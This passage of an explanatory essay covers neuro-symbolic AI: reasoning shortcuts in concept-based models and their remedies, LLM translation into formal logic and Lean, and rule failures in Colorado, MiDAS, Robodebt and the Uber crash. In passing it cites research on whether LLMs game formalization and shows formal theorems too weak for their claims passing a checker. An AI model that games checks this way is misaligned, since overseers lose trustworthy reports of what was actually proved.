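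One model tested on BDD-OIA made this compromise by learning some unnamed concepts alongside the labelled ones and passing both to a weighted sum. Its score for predicting actions was 70.8, nearly matching DeepProbLog's, and its concept score was 62.1, much higher than DeepProbLog's. But its actions were not guaranteed to obey the traffic rules, and each decision depended partly on concepts that nobody could name.

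A fixed rule layer allows less leakage because it can't learn a new use for the difference between concept scores of 0.92 and 0.97. A system that also learns its rules may learn the right concepts from concept labels and still learn the wrong rules.

### Training on several tasks

A second task can expose a misreading that the first one allows, as the ambulance's actions did for the car. The earlier digit example, trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, allowed 60 readings. Extra labels reduce the number by different amounts:

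- sum, and whether the first digit is larger: 15 readings
- sum and product: 4 readings
- sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger: 1 reading

The survey concludes that the sum and product leave only the correct reading in this example, which is slightly too optimistic. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also gets both right. Engineers can easily miss such a symmetry, so they have good reason to run a counting program before paying for more labels.

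In experiments by Marconato and colleagues, adding a well-chosen second task almost eliminated misread symbols. They trained networks on three pairs of digits. With semantic loss, a network that learned only addition scored 99.5 on labels and 0 on concepts. One that learned only multiplication scored 100 on labels and 76.1 on concepts, and it never recognised one of the digits. A network that learned both scored 100 on labels and 99.8 on concepts. With the other two methods, learning both tasks raised the concept scores to 99.8 and 98.3.

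Each extra task needs a full set of output labels, and someone has to invent the tasks. It is hard to think of tasks that would separate every pair of 21 driving concepts.

### Separating the inputs

As the XOR counts suggested, a network that processes each object separately can learn far fewer shortcuts. For example, it can't swap two digits that it never processes together. In the 2023 experiments with complete training sets, separating the inputs, which needed no extra labels, reduced the share of networks with shortcuts from as much as 100% to zero for all three methods on both tasks.

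That success depended on the training data. All the systems in the MNIST-EvenOdd results above read each digit separately, but their concept scores were still close to zero. Reading objects separately keeps a network from confusing one object's properties with another's, but the network can still consistently read 4 as 9.

In a street scene, separation also depends on another program to cut out each object. If that program misses a pedestrian, the concept extractor does not process that pedestrian at all.

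### Making the network redraw the image

Reconstruction adds a second network that is trained to redraw the original image from the detected concepts and a description of style, such as the slant of the handwriting. If the concept extractor labels both 2s and 5s as 4s, the second network lacks the information to draw the right digit. Its mistakes add to the training error, so training favors an extractor that labels the digits differently.

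Reconstruction can fail to prevent consistent swaps between symbols. If the extractor labels every 4 as a 9 and every 9 as a 4, the second network can learn to draw a 4 whenever it receives "9". On MNIST-EvenOdd, where such swaps fit the data, reconstruction alone left concept scores at 0.1 or below and cut the label score of Logic Tensor Networks from 98.1 to 76.3. But adding it to the concept labels and the penalty for neglecting digits raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 88.0 to 96.2, with a label score of 95.4.

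A busy road is much harder to redraw than a handwritten digit. According to the survey, the method is impractical for images like those in BDD-OIA unless engineers also supply the outlines of the objects.

### Prototypes from a few labelled examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a small number of labelled examples in a different way. Their network turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions. The average position of the labelled 4s becomes the prototype for "4", and the same goes for every other digit. The network then classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype:

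P(concept c) = exp(−d_c²) ÷ Σ exp(−d²)

where d_c is the distance to the prototype for c and the sum runs over all the alternatives. Suppose an image has a squared distance of 1 from "4" and 3 from "9", and is far from everything else. The probability of "4" is e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 0.88.

An ordinary network uses a labelled image of a 4 only when it trains on that image. A prototype network also uses it when training on unlabelled images, because it compares each of them with the labelled one. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show that if the images of each concept form their own separate cluster, labelling one example per concept rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence.

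They labelled one image of each digit for MNIST-EvenOdd and compared prototypes with the older remedies. The table gives concept F1 scores.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Those labels, plus a penalty for neglecting digits | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All of the above | 98 | 35 | 95 |
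| Prototypes from ten labelled images | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Ten labelled images alone don't explain the gain. The researchers also trained ordinary networks on the same ten, plus more than 150 altered copies, before the main training, and those networks scored between 39 and 55. On a logic puzzle with coloured shapes, however, this simpler approach did almost as well as prototypes, at 91 against 94 for DeepProbLog, probably because the shapes varied so little.

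DeepProbLog's score on the shape puzzle fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no example, and to 42 when two had none. A safety engineer might find it hardest to get examples of the rare hazards that matter most.

The driving result was much weaker. With 126 labelled images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score on BDD-OIA only from 8 to 16, and the scores varied so much between runs that the improvement is uncertain. Concept collapse fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35. The starting score of 8 is far below the 39.4 from 2023, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Pedestrians, traffic lights and lane markings appear together in one image at many sizes, so they may not form the neat clusters the method assumes.

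### Showing which concepts are doubtful

When engineers can't remove every shortcut, they can try to make the system's confidence reflect the ambiguity, which ordinary systems do badly. On MNIST-Half, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2 percentage points on sums but 69 points on digits. A user who saw that the system's confidence in its sums was justified would have had no reason to suspect the digits.

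The BEARS method trains several concept extractors in turn, rewarding each one for correct outputs and for detecting different concepts from those before it. For the car, one extractor might label both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, while another labels both as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions gives each label a probability of one half when a pedestrian appears. Both extractors label green lights the same way, so confidence in that concept stays high.

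A single network that treats its concepts as independent can't safely represent this doubt about which hazard is present. If it gave "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, the probability of at least one hazard would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the car would no longer be certain to stop. BEARS avoids this by averaging the extractors' probabilities for whole combinations of concepts. Each extractor gives a probability of 1 to there being at least one hazard, so the average still gives "stop" a probability of 1.

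On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's confidence gap on digits from 69 points to 37. An ordinary collection of networks, without BEARS's reward for detecting different concepts, reduced it only to 64. On BDD-OIA, where DeepProbLog had a label F1 of 72 and a concept F1 of 34, BEARS reduced the gap from 84 points to 58. These are large improvements, but a gap of 58 points still makes the stated confidence unreliable. Training time also grows with the number of extractors, usually five to ten. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains one network that fills in the concepts step by step instead of treating them as independent. According to the survey, it matches or improves on BEARS.

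Knowing which concepts are doubtful also reduces the number of labels needed. In the BEARS experiment on a puzzle with coloured shapes, the system started with ten labelled red squares and then requested labels for the objects it was least certain about. With BEARS, 50 further labels brought concept accuracy above 90%. Choosing objects by DeepProbLog's own confidence worked no better than choosing them at random, and both methods levelled off at about 75%.

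Another option is to replace the single answer with a short list. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method for making lists that contain the true answer at a chosen rate. Engineers run the finished system on labelled examples it did not train on. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, they rank the examples by the probability the system gave to the true answer and take the 90th highest probability. If it is 0.15, the list for a new image contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

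The new method, COCOCO, lists possible outputs and possible combinations of concepts, then uses the rules to remove entries that don't fit. Suppose the possible sums are 10 and 11, and the possible digit pairs are (4, 6), (5, 5) and (3, 6). COCOCO removes 11 because no pair adds up to it, and removes (3, 6) because its sum, 9, isn't on the list of sums.

Removing entries from a list can occasionally remove the true one. If each original list is guaranteed to contain the truth at least 90% of the time, and the rules are correct and complete, each shortened list is guaranteed to contain it at least 80% of the time. In a test on chest X-rays, where the output is the number of symptoms present, DeepProbLog gave the right number for 72% of the images but got all the symptoms right for only 47%, even though it had trained on concept labels. COCOCO's lists averaged 2.9 combinations of symptoms and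 contained the true one 83% of the time. An earlier method's lists contained it 91% of the time, but they averaged 5.3 combinations, many of which contradicted that method's own list of outputs.

A long list can warn users that a model may be misreading its symbols. On MNIST-EvenOdd without concept labels, DeepProbLog got 72% of the sums right but both digits right in only 13% of cases. The earlier method listed all 100 possible digit pairs for every image, while COCOCO listed about 12. For restaurant reviews, COCOCO's lists averaged 53 combinations of opinions, which is too many for most people to use. A variant lets users set a maximum length. On the X-rays, with limits of two outputs and five combinations, its lists contained the true output 91% of the time and the true symptoms 89% of the time.

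Conformal lists still require some labelled concepts, but only to check a finished system. The calculations become too heavy when there are many concepts, as in BDD-OIA. The guarantee is an average over all images, so the lists could fail much more often for a rare disease than for a common one. Like any test result, it holds only for images that resemble the labelled examples.

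## Language models that pass their reasoning to a logic solver or proof checker

Language models can misread text much as concept extractors misread images. A model that answers a legal question in ordinary prose may also skip a step or invent one, so researchers often have it translate the question into formal logic and leave the reasoning to a solver. The solver makes no logical errors, but it works only from the translation, so a wrong translation gives it the wrong premises.

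### From a sentence to a formula and back

Suppose a library has the rule "Borrowers who return a book late pay a fee unless they were in hospital." Ana returned a book late because she was in hospital, and she asks a chatbot whether she owes anything. The language model first has to turn the rule into a formula. A correct version is

late ∧ ¬hospital → fee

which means "if the book is late and the borrower was not in hospital, there is a fee". Now suppose the model loses the "not":

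late ∧ hospital → fee

The model correctly adds two facts about Ana, "late" and "hospital". The solver derives "fee", and the model turns this back into English as "Ana owes a fee because she returned the book late and was in hospital." This answer is wrong even though the derivation is valid.

Even the correct formula doesn't settle whether Ana owes a fee. It only gives a condition under which borrowers pay, so the solver returns "unknown" for everyone else. Most readers would take "unless" to mean that hospital patients are exempt, which needs a second rule, hospital → ¬fee. But that rule would contradict any other rule that charged Ana a fee, such as one for damaging the book, so someone has to decide what the library meant.

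*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies such errors, drawing partly on Barker-Plummer and colleagues' 2008 analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students. Besides losing a negation, a translator may confuse "all" with "some" or turn "if A then B" into "if B then A". A model that translates several sentences together may also leave out a premise or make one up. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out that these mistakes produce well-formed logic, so parsers and theorem provers can't detect them.

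A mistranslation can also give the right answer. If the model drops the hospital exception and writes "late → fee", the solver will still be right about every late borrower who was not in hospital. The library could test its chatbot on hundreds of these borrowers without finding the mistake. *LOGICPO* (2025) notes that errors of meaning are especially hard to measure when the logical outcome is correct.

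### How often a translation means what the text meant

Three systems from 2023, Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, established this way of pairing a language model with a solver. Logic-LM could use several logical languages and tried to repair its own faulty translations. LINC generated several translations of the same problem and took a majority vote over the solver's verdicts. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues tested Logic-LM and LINC on questions about policy documents. Logic-LM failed to formalise the material in 1,149 of 1,689 attempts, and LINC failed in 696.

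Formal code written by newer models fails to run far less often, so errors of meaning are the bigger worry. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured both problems with 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. Models translated each statement into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a program can check. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it as well formed. To count as faithful, it also had to get at least 9 out of 10 from two language models that compared it with the original.

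An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced statements that compiled in 87.2% of cases, but only 57.7% counted as faithful. Three human reviewers examined all the rejected statements, and the majority confirmed real errors in 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between those figures. In one case, the textbook said that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix, which is true if every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's mathematics library assigns the value 0 to the inverse of a matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every condition in the agent's version without containing the identity.

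Lean's error messages caused much of the gap. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, of which 45 counted as faithful. With the error messages, it wrote 203 that compiled, of which 127 counted as faithful, so the number that compiled but weren't counted as faithful rose from 9 to 76. The messages helped the model write Lean that compiled, but didn't show whether its statements matched the textbook.

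The latest models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote statements that compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's statements. Most of the 54 remaining rejections seem to have been the judge's mistakes, as a further review attributed only 4 to translation errors. That review relied on two language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, and in an earlier test it had missed about one in six human-confirmed errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted statements, and both tested models may have seen the textbooks in training. The overall error rate is therefore unknown, but it has clearly fallen substantially for textbook mathematics.

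Automatic warnings about bad translations become less useful as translation improves. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, the judge catches 270 of them and rejects 70 good ones, so 79% of its warnings are right. If only 10 are bad, it catches 9 and rejects 99 good ones, so only 8% of its warnings are right. People who go through eleven false alarms for each real error may stop checking the warnings.

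Engineers outside mathematics often have no correct formal version to compare a translation with. They can instead translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), rules that failed this test had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. The test would not catch the library's error, because an accurate English translation of the faulty formula would be "borrowers who were in hospital pay a fee for late books", which would translate back into the same formula.

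Another substitute is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this to medical device requirements and finds that it exposes ambiguities. Differences between the translations can show the manufacturer which requirements to rewrite, but agreement is weaker evidence, as it is with concept extractors.

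### Whether the solver still helps

Today's language models reason much better in prose than those of 2023, but a solver can still make them more accurate. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, tested this on 240 legal questions that required chains of two to four steps. In some of them a middle link was missing, so the conclusion didn't follow. A language model given the relevant rules got 87.9% of all the questions right, but only 75.8% of those with a missing link. When the model only extracted the facts and a solver did the derivation, the scores rose to 98.8% and 99.2%. The researchers examined twelve of the purely neural failures and found that each had skipped exactly one link. Giving the neural methods two to three times as much computation for reasoning did not fix this.

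CPUNeSy, the system the paper introduces, also restricts which facts the language model may pass to the solver. In the library example, the model could supply "late" or "hospital" but not "fee", because a fee has to follow from a rule. The system extracts the facts twice and abstains if the two attempts lead to different answers. For contracts, a language model also rechecks the facts against the source. On the legal chains, these controls did not make CPUNeSy more accurate than the plain solver, but it answered 233 of the 240 questions and got none of those wrong.

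The controls made a larger difference on two public tests, one on claims about what contracts contain and the other on medical calculations based on patient notes. The table compares CPUNeSy with the better of two purely neural methods that used the same language model.

| Task | Language model | Neural accuracy | CPUNeSy accuracy, abstentions counted as errors | Share CPUNeSy answered | Accuracy on those answers |
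|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Seed | 79.6% | 81.4% | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| Contracts | DeepSeek | 79.9% | 70.9% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Medical calculations | Seed | 76.2% | 72.5% | 78.0% | 92.9% |
| Medical calculations | DeepSeek | 85.5% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 95.2% |

CPUNeSy's impressive results in the last column may be partly due to abstaining on the hardest cases, while the neural methods had to answer every case. If an abstention counts as a mistake, CPUNeSy did worse in three of the four comparisons. When the same language model, without the checks, answered the medical cases CPUNeSy had declined, overall accuracy rose to about 90% for both models. A hospital using that arrangement would have to mark which answers the system had checked.

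Results also depended on the language model. On the legal chains, CPUNeSy beat the neural methods with two models, tied with one and did 7.9 percentage points worse with two others, which tended to repeat the same misreading on both attempts. Rechecking the contract facts helped somewhat with DeepSeek, withholding 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had passed the comparison, along with 51 correct ones. With Seed, it withheld more correct answers (14) than wrong ones (8 of 128).

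Li and colleagues warn that a model can misread a contract or clinical note even when the inference that follows passes verification. For example, a patient's notes might give one creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) from admission and another from two days later. If the model picks the older one, the number still has the right type and unit, and the program will calculate a drug dose from the outdated level without any arithmetical error.

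### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a checker of this kind to organisations whose chatbots answer questions about their policies. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and was still advertising up to 99% accuracy in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

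The product first uses a language model to turn a policy document into formal rules, which staff can review. When the chatbot answers a question, the system translates the exchange into logic three separate times, and a solver tests whether the translations agree. If they do, the solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules, and the system labels the answer "Valid" only if it does.

An and colleagues, who work mostly at AWS, give an example in which the solver clearly helps. A park charges $50, less 25% in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and everyone pays 10% tax. Visitors can also cover up to half the price with credits, which are worth a dollar each and cost 60 cents, but anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks in the low season whether that is enough, and the chatbot answers no. Without credits the visit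 costs

(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75,

so the answer looks right, and two Claude models from 2025 accepted it. The solver found that the visitor could buy 15 credits for $9. The price before tax would then be 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125, and the total would be

(38.125 − 15 + 9) × 1.10 ≈ $35.34.

The nearest figure to the advertised 99% in An and colleagues' paper is a "soundness" of 99.4%, which they define as

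soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions).

In the main test, the system made 1,689 decisions and wrongly approved 10 answers. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Overall, 42.4% of its decisions were right.

A checker can easily get a high soundness score by being cautious, since one that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. A high score can also reflect how good the chatbot already is. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, a checker that approved all of them would have a soundness of 99%. A customer who receives an answer marked "Valid" would want to know how often such answers are right, which in this test was 169 times out of 179, or 94.4%.

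An and colleagues openly report the low approval rate and defend their choice of measure. They argue that companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval, and that these companies can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to an employee. This is reasonable when a wrong approval would do serious harm. But wrong approvals can also be limited without a solver. When three language models judged the answers and all had to agree, they wrongly approved 30 and rightly approved 366, so 92.4% of their approvals were right, only slightly below Amazon's rate.

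The test conditions also differed from normal use in ways that could have made the results better or worse. The researchers created many of the wrong answers mechanically, for instance by removing a condition or switching yes and no, and they acknowledge that real chatbot errors may look different. Nobody had corrected the formal rules by hand, although AWS recommends that customers do this for their policies. In a study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human revision reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44. That study had only 62 test cases, and the researchers had used some of them while revising the rules.

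The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated, then lists exceptions in a later part. Before the revision, the language model had turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions, so the rules contradicted each other about a passenger whom the airline had refused to let on board. The policy also allows a refund for a delay of at least five hours, without making clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it. The solver can detect the contradiction, but only the airline can decide whether it meant to include those passengers.

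Human review may fail too if people can't follow the formal rules. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied people reviewing changes to rules about access to cloud computers. On the hardest part of the task, they were right 39% of the time, compared with 93% when they had a tool that summarised exactly which requests the rules allowed. AWS offers a "fidelity report" that links each extracted rule to the sentences it came from, which is valuable with long documents. An and colleagues' system extracted 1,467 rules from one 274-page policy.

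### Why a small checker can vouch for an opaque model

Mathematics offers the strongest case for trusting symbolic systems. A formal proof states every step, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts it only if each step follows by fixed rules. Lean's kernel, the part that makes the final check, is small compared with the software that searches for proofs. It applies the same test whether the proof came from a mathematician or from a neural network that nobody understands.

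Proof checking largely answers the objection that a correct output doesn't show correct reasoning. A proof contains all the reasoning needed to justify its conclusion, unlike a car's decision to stop, which doesn't include the process that led to it. The network may have found the proof through a lucky guess or a misleading analogy, but that doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. The proof may reveal little about how the network found it.

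The method is especially useful for very long proofs. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic components of all finite symmetries, and the human proof that the known list is complete is about 15,000 pages long. Few people could check all of it, and even a careful expert can accept a plausible step that doesn't follow. Lean checked every step of the version that Axiom's AI system produced.

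The checker itself can have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a recent bug that affected Lean's soundness, meaning its ability to reject proofs of false statements. Once developers fix such a bug, people can recheck old proofs, but this may take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the post's author to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory checking the 13 million lines of code. The check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

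### Whether the theorem is the one people wanted

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the mathematical claim. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The Xena post gives a Lean version that looks right but uses a number type that includes 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

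If a mistake in the formal statement makes a theorem false, people tend to notice because nobody can complete the proof. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof will pass and only someone who compares the formal statement with the original claim will notice that it establishes less.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came "with Lean code" could easily have thought it did. The company's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, raised a similar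 concern. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published material, which includes a Lean version, narrowed the claim OpenAI had first announced.

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory received much closer scrutiny. The company's model had proved that the theory, which is part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* announced that the physicist David Gross would chair a group to interpret the result. The written proof was 1,147 pages long. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee planned to release the Lean version first.

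Lean had checked the logic line by line, so the committee did not have to. On 3 November its five members reported that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Later that month, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory its model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on, which no proof checker could have detected.

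Even a correct statement can take a long time to read. Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. When the Xena post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully. The author considered the proof itself the best evidence that they were right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the theorem's list, the claim that the list is complete would have been false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. The proof is weaker evidence against other mistakes, because a complete list stays complete if someone adds an extra entry.

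Comparing a formal statement with the intended one is still much easier in mathematics than in law or medicine. Mathematicians share precise definitions, many of which are already in Lean's main library, where experts have checked them. They can test a new definition by proving that it has familiar properties, much as the Yang–Mills committee did. They also need to get a theorem's statement right only once, after which anyone can rely on the result. Even so, in Zhang and colleagues' study, 18 of the 227 textbook statements were false as written or had lost some of their context, and two human reviewers could disagree about whether a translation was faithful.

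Legislators may use a word such as "reasonable" because they want judges to interpret it case by case, so a programmer who gives it an exact definition has changed the law. There may also be no familiar result that would reveal the mistake. Even with perfect rules, someone has to establish the facts. A system that calculates drug doses has to read a new set of notes correctly for every patient, whereas proving a theorem about finite groups involves no such step.

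## Where the rules come from, and what happens when they are wrong or run out

A rule layer guarantees only that a system follows the rules people gave it. If those rules are wrong, the system can do serious harm without breaking any of them. Marra and colleagues add that incorrect or overly strict rules can make a system perform worse.

### How people obtain rules

MYCIN's builders found it hard to get rules from experts. Laws and official guidelines are already written down, so encoding their rules may look like little more than copying.

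The legal scholar Danielle Citron explains in *Technological Due Process* (2008) why policy is hard to translate into code. In a typical government system, programmers enter the policy into decision tables, and a separate program called a rules engine applies the tables to each case. Programming languages have a much smaller vocabulary than laws do, and few programmers are experts in welfare policy. They may also prefer questions with yes-or-no answers. For example, the American food stamp programme limits unemployed adults without children to three months of help. The law has six exceptions to that limit, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer may be tempted to encode the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

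Officials can distort the rules too. If written policy is ambiguous or contradicts itself, front-line staff may develop their own policy, and programmers may encode that instead. Language models can now do some of the encoding, but they make the kind of translation errors described earlier.

A program can also extract rules from records of past decisions, as CORELS did with criminal records in Florida. Ho, Martin and colleagues describe an American state agency that said its AI system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog of claims in a month. But past decisions show what officials did, which may not be what the law required. If caseworkers had been wrongly turning away disabled people, a program trained on their decisions could learn to do the same, and it would still score well when tested against the records.

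Rules from any of these sources can fail because someone encoded them wrongly, because they leave out a case, or because they correctly encode a policy that is unjust or unlawful. Four well-documented systems show these failures. Three were government systems that made decisions purely by written rules and arithmetic. The fourth, a self-driving test car, combined learned perception with programmed logic.

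### Colorado's nine hundred wrong rules

Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the Colorado Benefits Management System. The system helped decide who could get food stamps and Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. Citron took the figure from the state's notes on its corrections.

One wrong rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer if they exceeded income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another rejected pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". A third cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, in violation of Colorado law. Other errors gave food stamps to students who worked too few hours to qualify.

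These rules contributed to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. In 2006, state auditors sampled cases and found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases, though faulty data may have caused some of those errors.

Colorado had tried the system in a few counties for only twenty days before extending it statewide, and the contractor had not tested whether the rules matched the policy. Caseworkers had to enter fictitious data to get around the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) describes long-standing usability problems and major compliance failures that put the system in the news several times.

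Florida's system had a different fault. In 2005 its online form made applicants choose their status from a menu with no option for a relative claiming on behalf of a child. State law allowed such relatives to claim, but caseworkers could not help them because the form was the only way to apply. The program had no rule against these families, but it excluded them because it had no symbol for them, much as MYCIN had no symbol for death.

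### Michigan's fraud formula

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud. The federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS could flag a discrepancy in someone's records, send out a questionnaire, use logic trees (branching series of fixed questions) to decide whether the person had committed fraud, issue a notice and begin collection, all without human involvement. Collection could mean taking tax refunds or part of the person's wages.

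MiDAS classified anyone who failed to return the questionnaire as having committed fraud, according to the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). It also spread a person's quarterly income evenly over the weeks of the quarter, according to an earlier opinion in the same litigation, available on vLex. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. The formula gives her an income of $500 for every week, including those in which she truthfully reported earning nothing, so she appears to have lied.

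Michigan's error rate depends on which cases one counts. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had reviewed some of the fraud findings and judged 93% of those wrong. Seven years later, the agency's director still cited that figure in a letter to the state's auditors to explain why the agency was replacing the system (Dale, 2023). The completed review produced lower figures. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reported reversing 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer made alone and 44% of another 22,589 that the computer started and an investigator then handled, or about 70% overall.

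These figures count false findings of fraud, not wrong payments. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS had records of wages and payments but not of anyone's intentions, so it inferred fraud from signs such as an unreturned questionnaire.

The averaging was the agency's own practice, not a programmer's error. Partway through the review, the agency attributed 72% of its reversals in cases with staff involvement to averaged wages (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). By then the US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people whom MiDAS had falsely accused (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

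### Robodebt, which worked as designed

From 2015, Australia's government used a similar formula on a larger scale to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their wages, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program took a person's wages for the whole year from tax records, divided them equally among 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the government invited the person to disprove it with evidence, and demanded repayment from anyone who couldn't.

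Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then stops work, claims a benefit and correctly reports no income. The formula spreads her earnings over the whole year, at A$500 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$500 each time she claimed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme, points out in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

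The program divided correctly every time. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the method was flawed from the outset. It did not calculate income as the Social Security Act required, and its results were often inaccurate. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Because the program followed its specification, engineers could not have found this fault by testing it against that specification.

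### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car's software classified nearby objects using radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Programmed logic then predicted where each object would go, based on its recent movements and a typical "goal" for its class. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane.

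According to an early report by federal investigators, quoted in Fortune (2019), the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The more exact final report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, states that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that one of them would cross, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

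The software never classified this woman as a pedestrian. It first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. At that speed, the car could have stopped in roughly 40 metres, even within the braking limits engineers had programmed. But the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. After each switch, it did not use her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane.

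The software finally predicted an unavoidable emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A programmed rule then delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. Another prevented hard braking if it could only soften the crash, not prevent it. Engineers had relied on the human operator to take over, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor oversight of operators. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with Uber's own.

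The failures in perception and logic made each other worse. If the software had steadily recognised a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path despite the missing goal. It might also have done so without knowing what she was, if programmers had let it keep her earlier positions each time its classification of her changed.

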